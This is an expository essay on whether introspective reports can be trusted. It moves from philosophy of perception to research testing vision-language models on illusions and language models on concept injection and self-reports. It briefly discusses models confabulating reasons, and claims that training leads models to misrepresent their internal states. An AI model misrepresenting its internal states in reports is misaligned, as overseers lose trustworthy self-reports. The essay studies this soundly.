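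This also answers Schwitzgebel's explanation of why people are so confident about their experience, which is that nobody ever shows them they are wrong. Someone who misjudges their hunger may find out within the hour. But success at a task doesn't prove that introspection was responsible. Spener acknowledges that a machine could focus the binoculars, and that a regular customer might order the usual size out of habit. According to Bayne, Schwitzgebel considers it an open question how many everyday abilities depend on introspection.

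In the laboratory, researchers can compare reports with performance. Bayne argues that if a mismatch between the two counts against a report, a match should count in its favour. If someone says that a 100 mm line with fins looks longer than a plain line of the same length, and then sets the plain line to 112 mm to match it, their performance supports their report. However, patients with blindsight can identify shapes that they say they don't see, so good performance isn't always a sign of experience.

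Brain measures have a similar limitation. Patients' brain activity matched the word they reported hearing through noise, which was good support for their reports. But the researchers had learned to interpret this activity by studying responses to ordinary speech. To treat it as a sign of what someone experiences, they had to assume that people hear ordinary speech much as they say they do. We can therefore use brain measures to extend our trust in reports from easy cases to harder ones, but not to replace that trust.

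Comparing several methods helps if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose there are three ways to test whether one line looks longer than another. Each has two possible answers and gives the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of the time and all three will be right 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, of the time. When they agree, they are therefore wrong only about 1.5 per cent of the time. If the errors have a common cause, such as people's expectations in the rubber hand experiments, agreement is much weaker evidence that the methods are right.

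Dennett's *heterophenomenology* lets researchers begin without knowing how reliable introspection is. As Peels describes it, researchers treat what people say as data about what they believe about their experience, then try to explain those beliefs without assuming they are true. If a viewer says the top line looks longer, the researcher starts with the fact that she believes it does. She may believe this because the line does look longer to her, or because she has read about the illusion. Experiments can help decide between these explanations.

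Dennett's method of treating introspective reports as evidence of what people believe about their experience is a sensible way to start, and it still lets researchers conclude that a report is true. Peels finds it odd that Dennett calls introspection unreliable but also gives people full authority over how things seem to them. The two claims are compatible if "how things seem" covers only what people believe. But many philosophers think there is also an experience that the belief is about, and that a science of the mind should explain that experience too.

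### Whether illusions undermine themselves as evidence

Much of the evidence against introspection is itself introspective, including people's second thoughts about how much of a desk looks clear, so it would be worthless if introspection were. Schwitzgebel needs only one of their two answers to be wrong, and that is a fair argument that introspection sometimes errs. But the contradiction shows only that at least one answer is wrong, and we may have good reasons to believe the other.

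The Müller-Lyer illusion depends less on introspection than it may appear to. A ruler can correct someone who believes one line is longer, and guppies show the illusion without reporting anything. Introspection becomes important when someone knows the lines are equal but says they still look unequal.

Anyone who uses this persistent illusion as evidence is relying on people's reports that the lines look unequal, so they can't consistently conclude that people never know how things look to them. They can still doubt reports about the whole visual field or the causes of a choice. The measurements support trusting people about a large, stable effect that shows up in several ways, but other claims have to be tested separately.

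### Whether experience itself could be an illusion

Some philosophers think introspection is wrong about something much more basic. *Phenomenal consciousness* is what it feels like to have an experience, such as tasting chocolate or being in pain. *Illusionism* holds that it doesn't exist, although it persistently seems to. Keith Frankish popularised the name in 2016. The view appeals to people who think the mind is entirely physical but can't see how physical processes could produce feelings. If there are no such feelings, scientists only have to explain why there seem to be.

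Illusionists can accept that "I'm in pain" is meaningful. Frankish suggests that it refers to a real physical state that matters to psychology, but that introspection misrepresents this state as having a felt quality.

The mistakes people make in introspection give only weak support to illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. If someone miscounts the people in a room, that is no reason to think the room is empty. Similarly, someone who is wrong about how much of a desk looks clear is mistaken about what their experience is like, but most people would say they still had an experience. Such mistakes help illusionists mainly by removing the objection that nobody could be wrong about their own consciousness.

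Measuring the lines with a ruler exposes the Müller-Lyer illusion, but we have no comparable way to show that experience is missing. A brain scan can show activity, but it can't settle the matter because illusionists and their opponents disagree about whether that activity involves phenomenal consciousness. Illusionists therefore have to rely on theoretical arguments, chiefly that consciousness doesn't fit into a physical account of the world. These arguments could still be right, but visual illusions add little support to them.

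Kammerer, who is sympathetic to illusionism, points out a further difference. He is convinced that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. He finds it much harder to imagine that everything seems exactly as if he were in pain when he isn't. We can imagine the student with the icicle mistaking cold for pain, but we can't imagine that it seems to him in every way that he feels pain when he doesn't. Kammerer thinks no existing illusionist theory explains this difficulty.

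He suggests that people introspect using concepts from a naive theory of the mind that gives experiences a special role in knowledge. These concepts might make illusionism sound absurd even if it were true. Opponents of illusionism have a simpler explanation, that we can't imagine it being true because it is impossible.

### From illusions to doubt about all perception

An older argument uses illusions to cast doubt on perception in general. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. According to the *argument from illusion*, the viewer must be aware of something bent. The stick isn't bent, so the viewer must be aware of something else, which philosophers such as A. J. Ayer called a *sense-datum*. Since seeing accurately can feel just like having an illusion, the conclusion is that people are directly aware only of sense-data. They would then have to infer that sticks exist,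 and a sceptic could ask how they know the inference is right.

The philosopher J. L. Austin attacked this argument in lectures published in 1962 as *Sense and Sensibilia*. He denied that if something looks bent, something must *be* bent. If someone disguises a church as a barn, we see a church that looks like a barn, and we needn't suppose that there is also a barn in the mind. Similarly, someone looking at the Müller-Lyer figure sees two equal lines that look unequal, without also seeing two unequal mental lines.

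Austin also doubted that illusions closely resemble accurate perception. A stick in water doesn't look just like a bent stick on dry land, because we can see the water. Even if two things look exactly alike, they can be different kinds of thing, like a lemon and a piece of soap made to look like a lemon.

Finally, he argued that it makes sense to speak of the senses deceiving us only if they usually don't. People find out that the two Müller-Lyer lines are equal by reading a ruler, which means relying on their eyes. This doesn't refute someone who wonders whether all of life is a dream, but such a person can't use the illusion as evidence, because they would have no reason to believe what the ruler seems to show.

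Helmholtz's theory of unconscious inference does not imply that sense-data exist either, because vision can work out the length of a line on a page without the viewer first observing a mental line and reasoning from it.

Sense-data were attractive partly because they seemed to offer certainty, since even someone who was wrong about the stick could surely not be wrong about the bent shape that appeared to them. Schwitzgebel thinks this is almost exactly backwards. He is surer that his burrito contains cheese than he is of what its "cheesy" taste is like, and suspects that he partly works out the taste from knowing about the cheese. If he is right, people who stop trusting their eyes because of illusions won't find anything more certain by describing their experience instead.

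## How to tell whether an AI system has an illusion or recognises a picture

Newly sighted children are unlikely to be repeating a textbook when they say which Müller-Lyer line is longer, but a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, could be. Famous illusion figures are common on the internet, usually next to an explanation of what people see and what is really there, so the model's training data almost certainly contain many of them. When the model answers "the top line looks longer", it may have represented the lines as unequal, or it may have recognised the figure and given the usual answer.

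### Networks with nothing to recall

Some earlier networks avoided this problem because they had no language. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to remove noise, remove blur or correct colours in photographs, then tested them on pictures in which identical greys look different to people. The noise-removing network shifted the greys in the direction people see in four of five illusions, but the other two networks shifted them the opposite way in one of the illusions. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) warned that such networks can respond quite differently from people even when an illusion deceives the networks.

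Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained a network to predict the next frames of a video, using about 530,000 frames from cameras that people wore on their caps at Disney World. They then gave it the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. The network predicted rotation in the direction people see, and hardly any for similar rings that people see as still. It can't have learned this from descriptions of the illusion, because it was trained only on video.

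### Illusions reported where there are none

With vision-language models, recall became a serious alternative explanation for reports of illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten illusions to remove the trick, for example by drawing Müller-Lyer arrows with plainly unequal shafts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the simple control pictures.

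Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked separately what each figure was actually like and how it appeared. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75 per cent of genuine illusions, compared with 62.5 per cent for people. The researchers then altered the figures GPT-4o had got right, so that the circle or line that looks bigger really was bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly only 14 per cent of the time, and its usual mistake was to say that the two were still equal.

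The same problem occurs with pictures that aren't illusions. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and made similar changes to other familiar things, such as flags and animals. Five leading models averaged 17 per cent accuracy on the altered pictures, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the originals.

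Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measured how much of this failure depends on the illusion. Their test, VI-Probe, alters 27 classic illusions by graded amounts so that the textbook answer becomes false. It also includes matching control pictures without the parts that cause the illusion. Each question comes in two forms, such as "are they the same?" and "are they different?", and a model has to get both right:

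| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 percentage points on the illusions and by 44 on the controls. Trouble seeing small differences could therefore explain about half of the fall on the illusions, but the rest depended on the familiar figure. Other models behaved differently, and Haiku did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

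Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's accuracy by 64 points for altered pictures but lowered it by 84 for originals. They take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But a model that switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" would show the same trade-off. The instruction may have changed GPT-5's criterion for answering "different" more than its sensitivity to differences.

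Models can now score much higher on this kind of test with help. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) got Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.5 per cent on 630 pictures from a competition based on the same problem. They did this partly by weakening the illusions, for example by laying a mirror image of one circle over the other so that any difference in size showed up as a ring. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they told the model to answer "equal" unless the difference was dramatic. These methods help the model answer correctly, but they can't show whether it has the illusion.

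### The instruction ladder

The best design so far comes from Eiji Watanabe, who also led the work on the rotating snakes. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 25 illusions from scratch, each in a standard, a reversed and a control version. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, the two lines swap fins, so the other line should look longer, and in the control the lines have no fins. Watanabe drew each version four times in varying colours, sizes and positions, making 300 pictures in total.

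Each picture came with eight wordings, which for the Müller-Lyer figure were roughly these:

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that the line that should look shorter is slightly longer, then "which looks longer?" |
| 0 | "Which line looks longer?" |
| 1 | The same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | "Which line is actually longer?" |
| 3 | A statement that this is an illusion, then "which looks longer?" |
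| 4 | A statement that this is an illusion of length, then the same question |
| 5 | The illusion's name, then the same question |
| 6 | A statement that the lines are equal, then "even so, which line looks longer?" |

Watanabe wrote three paraphrases of each wording and asked each one 16 times, for a total of 115,200 questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each answered the full set twice, once with thinking (extra reasoning before the answer) and once with as little thinking as the model allows, for a total of 460,800 answers.

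Thirteen of the illusions have two sides, such as a top line and a bottom line. For these, Watanabe ignores answers of "same" and calculates

D = answers naming the illusion side / answers naming either side

across the normal and reversed pictures. Suppose the top line should look longer in 100 normal pictures and the bottom line in 100 reversed ones. A model that always says "top" names the illusion side in all of the first group and none of the second, so its D is 100/200, or 0.5. A D above 0.5 means that the answers follow the fins and not just a preference for one side.

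The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a triangle in the Kanizsa figure. For these,

Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed pictures − share on control pictures

If a model reports a triangle in 95 per cent of Kanizsa figures and 95 per cent of controls whose notches face outwards, its Δ is 0. Recognising the general layout therefore doesn't count as an illusion.

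| Setting | Illusion answers about fact (step 2) | Illusion answers about appearance after the truth (step 6) | D at step 6 | Illusions with a clear effect at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, little or no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, little or no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

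Asking about the physical fact nearly eliminated the illusion answers. They returned when the question was about appearance, even when it stated the truth, much as the lines still look unequal to people who have measured them. Naming the illusion also made no difference. Of the additions to the appearance question, only a warning not to be fooled reduced illusion answers.

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even when shown the control picture. In every setting, they nearly always called the Fraser spiral's control a spiral, said that the controls for two motion illusions moved or shimmered, and reported a triangle in the Kanizsa control. The fifth figure was the rotating snakes, whose control looks still to people. Haiku gave the same direction whichever way the rings should have seemed to turn. But Sonnet with thinking named the predicted direction 99 per cent of the time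 at step 0, so its answers must have depended on the picture's details as well as the figure's fame.

For the other four figures, Δ was close to zero or negative, which shows that a familiar layout is enough to produce the answer. The illusion could still have an effect of its own that Δ misses, because a model that answers "yes" to nearly every control can hardly answer "yes" more often.

### What the answers leave open

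Watanabe concedes that the data don't show whether the models have something like a human illusion or have learned how people describe these figures. D excludes the effect of a habit of saying "top", but not the effect of a learned rule. A model that recognises the Müller-Lyer figure and has learned that the line with outward fins looks longer could reach a D of 1 by finding the outward fins, without comparing the lengths.

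The answers about fact have a similar weakness, because when the lines are equal, "same" is both the correct answer and the one textbooks give. Watanabe checked whether the models could detect a real difference of 10 per cent, and three of the four settings did so at least 99 per cent of the time, but only control pictures contained these differences. GPT-5 had failed when a familiar illusion contained a real difference, so the ladder should also include pictures of that kind.

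Thinking raised D, especially for Haiku. This makes sense if thinking helps the model identify the figure, but would be surprising if the illusion arose entirely in early image processing. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models answered. But Sonnet's answers did not follow the converging lines of the Ponzo illusion, which is also very well known. Simple recall doesn't easily explain that, unless Sonnet had learned the rule and failed to apply it to the new drawings.

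Recall alone would be less likely to reproduce the size of the illusion than its direction. Textbooks say which line looks longer, but seldom how much longer it would look in a new drawing. An experimenter could plot a model's psychometric curve and see whether its point of subjective equality changes with the length and angle of the fins as it does for people.

### Models that process sound

Tests of hearing have the same difficulties. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) compared ten models with 20 human listeners on ten illusions. A model's score is the share of its answers that match what people hear minus the share that match the physical signal.

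Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.48 on three illusions that depend mainly on acoustics, meaning its answers mostly matched the signal. One of these illusions is the missing fundamental, in which people hear a low pitch whose frequency is absent from the sound. The model scored 0.39 on seven illusions that also draw on knowledge of language or music, such as phonemic restoration. Kim and colleagues suggest that the human-like answers come from this knowledge rather than from processing sound as people do.

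A model could appear faithful to the signal and pass most of the controls without analysing the sound. If it always gave the opposite of the human answer to the three acoustic illusions, it would look completely faithful and get 89 per cent of their controls right. A model that always gave the human answer would earn a perfect score of 1 but get only 11 per cent of those controls right. Rewording the questions changed one model's average score by 0.6, more than most of the differences between models.

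### Measurements inside the model

To show that a model represents the lines as unequal, researchers would have to recover the lines' lengths from its internal activity and find that the fins distort those lengths. They would then have to remove the distortion and see whether the model's answer about how the lines look changed.

Researchers can already trace a model's recall separately from its use of visual evidence when an object looks wrong. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) did this by reading a model's most likely answer at each *layer*, or stage of processing. When the question was about most objects of a kind but the picture showed an unusual one, the remembered answer rose in the middle to late layers before the pictured answer overtook it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) identified components that focus on the surprising object, such as oranges on an operating table, when the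 picture overrides the model's stored knowledge.

The closest test of whether a model has an illusion uses a figure that models are unlikely to have learned about. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, showed people and models a short sloping line and a column of 11 dots, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot. The average answer from 131 people fell between the fourth and fifth dots, and only six people chose correctly. Five models also chose dots that were too low, and none of the four models asked to name the illusion did so in 80 attempts.

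The researchers then examined Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose internal workings are public. A simple decoder recovered the line's angle to within about 2 degrees, and the correct dot to within about 0.7 of a dot, from the part of the model that processes images. But the model's answers were wrong by more than four dots. In the part that produces language, "1" was the leading answer in the middle layers, but "5" overtook it towards the end. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the line accurately and then imposes a human-like bias, perhaps learned from the way people describe pictures in general. If so, its errors don't come from recalling this particular figure.

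However, the correct dot in this figure is at the top, so every mistake is in the same direction as people's. On the researchers' index, which runs from 0 for a correct answer to 10 for the largest possible error, random guesses would average 5, and three of the five models scored between 4.9 and 5.2. Qwen's answers varied too little to be random, but a habit of choosing a middle dot when unsure would explain them. The early lead of "1" is also hard to interpret, since it could be a default digit. Watanabe and colleagues recommend testing figures whose correct dot is in the middle of the column, which would help with both problems.

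Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, found nearly the opposite pattern in networks that remove noise from images. They used 35 pictures, each containing two patches of the same colour that look different to people. In one network's middle layers, activity differed between the patches at least twice as much with the surroundings that cause the illusion as without them. Switching off 140 channels sensitive to the illusion reduced this difference at a later stage by 44 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for random sets of channels. But inserting the illusion-related activity while a network processed an ordinary picture did not measurably change the colours it produced.

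An illusion can affect a network's internal activity without affecting its output. But if the activity differs between two identically coloured patches, it may only reflect their different surroundings, without representing the patches as different colours. The same doubt would apply to activity that changes when someone adds fins to a line. One test would be to train a decoder to estimate length from the network's activity for plain lines, then apply it to lines of equal length with inward or outward fins. If the decoder gives a greater length for the line with outward fins, the fins have changed the activity in the same way as a real increase in length.

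## How to check what an AI system reports about its own internal states

If you ask a language model what it is experiencing, it may answer that it feels curious or that it is a program with no feelings. Either answer alone is weak evidence. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of moods, sensations and trains of thought, so a model can describe an inner life convincingly whether or not the description is related to what is happening inside it. It can learn what people say about the Müller-Lyer figure in the same way.

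*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) points out that a language model never directly observes its own internal states during training, so ordinary training can't teach it to check its reports about them.

### What training teaches models to say about themselves

After a model has learned from text, its developers use *post-training* to favour some kinds of answer over others. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measures how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. In each of 4,595 conversations, a model said which creative-writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, responded to that prompt, and then described the quality of its thinking while it wrote. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences or experiences in 5 per cent of conversations at the first step but in 85 per cent at the last. The Qwen 3.5 models did so in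 82 to 95 per cent of conversations at both steps. Most of the other models seldom did so at either step.

The differences between models suggest that a model's answer depends heavily on who trained it and how someone asks. DeTure also concludes that developers are training models to misrepresent themselves, but the survey measured how often models issue denials, not why. Its last step began by citing research on introspection in models, which may have encouraged them to claim experiences. A model that chooses a prompt may still be correct when it denies having preferences, because "preference" can mean a felt liking or just a tendency to choose one thing over another.

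*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training changes what models report. The researchers trained models to prefer answers that affirmed having thoughts and internal states. Afterwards, the models were substantially better at reporting changes that the researchers had made inside them. A model can therefore deny a state that it could have reported. But it may also affirm a state because its developers rewarded that answer, so neither answer is informative until someone compares it with the model's internal state.

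### Putting a known state into a model

Researchers can put a known state into a language model, whereas they can't give a person a known experience to report. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. OLMo 3 32B, a model whose workings are public, uses 5,120 numbers per token at each of its 64 layers. Researchers can read and change these numbers.

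*Concept injection* adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's internal state to see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared online in 2025, describes how to do this with the Claude models made by Anthropic, where Lindsey works. For the concept of bread, the steps are roughly these:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it answers.
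2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The remainder is the vector for bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. On some trials, add the bread vector to the model's activations while it reads the question and answers. On control trials, add nothing.

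If h stands for the original activations, v for the vector and α for the strength of the injection, the new activations are

h′ = h + α × v

Suppose a model used only three numbers per token, which averaged (5, 2, 1) for bread and (3, 2, 2) for other words. The vector would be the difference, (2, 0, −1), and injecting it at strength 2 would add (4, 0, −2).

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. A trial counted as a success if the model said it detected something before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 control trials. Both Opus models date from 2025, so 20 per cent is a starting point rather than an estimate of what current models can do.

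In one example, the vector came from text written in capital letters. Before writing anything from which it could have guessed the concept, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It added that the thought stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that details like this may be confabulated, because researchers can use the experiment to check only that the model noticed an injection and named the right concept.

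Lindsey proposes four criteria for deciding whether a report shows introspective awareness:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something it doesn't |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model correctly calls itself a language model because training taught it to |
| Internality | The state affects the report from inside, not through text the model has already written | A model reads several of its own sentences about bread and concludes that it is thinking about bread |
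| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before or while it reports it | A model begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" only because the injection made that word likely |

Concept injection tests the first three fairly directly, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", but that alone doesn't explain why the model would say yes when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

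A more mundane explanation is that injections make models say yes to anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that injections did not make Claude models more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. But in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injections raised the tendency to say yes almost equally whatever the question, with a correlation of 0.999 between the real question and a control. When they replaced the yes-or-no question with tests that avoid this bias, models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) did better than chance. Larger models, including Gemma 4 models of up to 26 billion parameters, generally did better still.

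Lindsey also ran an experiment similar to the choice blindness studies with swapped photographs. Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The usual reply was that it was an accident. But when the vector for "bread" was injected into the activations before the forced answer, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it. Injecting the vector afterwards did not have a similar effect. The model's claim to have intended the word therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is evidence of grounding, even though the reason it gave was false.

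### Noticing a change and guessing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and measured detection and naming separately. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection on 54 per cent of trials but named the right concept on only 14 per cent. Llama's figures were 32 and 13 per cent. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

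A model that can roughly identify a concept researchers have injected should make related mistakes, such as "grief" for "sadness". When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75 per cent). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

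Three further experiments support this interpretation. When the researchers made the model output the injected word before the test began, it became much better at naming the concept but only slightly better at detecting an injection. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen named the right concept less often if the injection had been in later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones could take about 43. Qwen seems to first detect that something is unusual, and the continuing injection then seems to push the right word into its answer.

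Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent plausible reasons for their choices. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, "I detect an injected thought" may be a grounded report, while "it is about bread" often isn't, even when correct.

Qwen's detection of injections is less reliable than the control trials suggest. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. The researchers then concentrated on layers where this happened less. Even there, with one strong setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and it agreed in 16 per cent of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection, so it probably does detect some of them. But some of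 its yes answers must occur because it readily accepts strange claims while its activations are disturbed.

### Circuits for whether and where

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce its reports of injected concepts. The model has *gate* features that push it towards its default answer of "No". An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it, and together these suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes. When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The model could still often name the concept if they began its answer for it, because naming happens mainly in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting an injection and naming its content are largely separate.

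The gates depend on post-training. Before it, the model reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one, so its answers gave no information about whether an injection had occurred. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, learned to tell trials with an injection from those without during a stage of training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs did not have to be about injected thoughts.

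Post-training can also hide the ability. The researchers removed a pattern of activity that makes models refuse requests. Correct detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A false-alarm rate of exactly 0 won't go into the formulas for sensitivity and the criterion, but suppose the true rate was 1 in 1,000. Then

before: d′ = −1.24 − (−3.09) = 1.85 and c = 2.16

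after: d′ = 0.35 − (−1.45) = 1.80 and c = 0.55

On that assumption, the model was no better at telling injections from normal trials, but it needed much less evidence to report one. People who are reluctant to say they saw a faint light can similarly seem unable to see it. The low detection rates in ordinary models may reflect caution as much as poor access to their internal states.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models where a change had been made instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They showed three smaller models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that token's label or "none", and the researchers scored the first token of its answer. Average accuracy on injected trials ranged from 44 to 66 per cent across the models, compared with 10 per cent for guessing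 among the positions. The researchers had preselected the 300 concepts that worked best, so accuracy would be lower for typical ones. With the digits in shuffled order, one model correctly answered "none" on only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

A model uses *attention heads* to move information from one token to another. Zou and colleagues found that 32 heads in each model's middle layers influence whether it reports a change, while one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it names. To test this, they combined the first group's output from an injection at one position with the second group's output from an injection at a different position. The models named the second position on 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the first on 3 to 5 per cent. This is good causal evidence about how the models produce the report, but it doesn't settle whether they represent the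 change as a change in themselves.

### Altered text or altered states

A model that reports something odd might not be able to tell whether the oddity is in its activations or in the text it is reading. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition to Lindsey's experiment in which they changed the prompt but not the activations. For example, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could choose only between "injected thought" and "nothing", they often called the altered prompt an injected thought.

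That alone could be a sensible choice between two poor options, but Singh and colleagues then added a third answer for changes to the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injected thought", while Gemma usually said that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably distinguish changes to the text from injected thoughts.

This result is compatible with another of Lindsey's experiments, though the two seem to conflict. That experiment injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, and all the Claude models did much better than chance at both repeating the sentence and, when asked, naming the word they were "thinking" about. But the instructions specified which kind of information to give. A model could retrieve the text under one instruction and the injected concept under another, yet be unable to tell which kind of change had occurred. Singh and colleagues couldn't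 test the Claude models in this way, and the answers of the models they did test were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so their result shows only that some models fail to make the distinction.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applies a similar test to models that process images. In one condition, the model receives a plain grey picture while researchers inject a concept such as "airplane". It has to say what the main visible object is, whether a concept was injected, and which one. To pass, it must name the airplane as a thought without also reporting it as visible. Scoring the answers separately shows whether a failing model missed the injection, misidentified the concept or mistook it for part of the picture.

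### When a simple probe beats the model

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) investigated how hard it is for a language model to say where its activations were changed. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations throughout one of them, and asked it which sentence had been altered. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's activations just before it answered.

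| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance accuracy is one in nine, or 11.1 per cent. Early in training, the location was therefore already easy to read from the model's activations, although the model could not report it. An early model may not understand the question, and the probe had the advantage of 288 labelled examples. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe found the right sentence 37 per cent of the time.

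The architecture carries a trace of the disturbance forward, so reporting the location doesn't require a general ability to inspect internal states. Rubin and colleagues also chose this setting after trying others. The released model's accuracy was 89.6 per cent with the disturbance at layer 0, but 37.7 per cent with it at layer 6. A single percentage for introspection therefore means little without the layer and strength of the disturbance.

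Their base model, which had not been through post-training, could locate a change. This is consistent with Macar and colleagues' finding that base models couldn't detect whether a change was present. A model that answers yes too readily on both injected and normal trials can still pick the most disturbed of nine sentences when it has to choose.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

Felix Binder and colleagues tested language models against an outside observer, as Nisbett and Wilson had tested people. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its behaviour more accurately than the second did, and Binder and colleagues concluded that it had *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of its own states that an equally informed outsider could not match.

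Siyuan Song and colleagues suggested instead that models are better at predicting similar models, and every model is most similar to itself. They tested this by studying what models report about their own knowledge of language. Once they accounted for similarity, they found that models had no additional advantage in predicting themselves. Binder's comparison would be a better test if the second model were a near-copy of the first, since a near-copy may predict the first model's behaviour well without access to its internal states.

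Even a real advantage would not show that a model had examined its current state. If a researcher asks a model how it would answer a question, the model could work out the answer and then describe it. Similarly, people can say "it would look longer to me" without looking at the Müller-Lyer figure. Lindsey prefers to call this ability self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

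Comparing a model with an outside predictor can also expose tests that only appear to involve internal states. In one design, researchers measured whether a model's activations favoured a fact it had learned or a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level for new cases. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time about how strongly its activations favoured the learned fact. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the initial representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 57 per cent of the time. The model's correct predictions are therefore not evidence that it consulted its activations.

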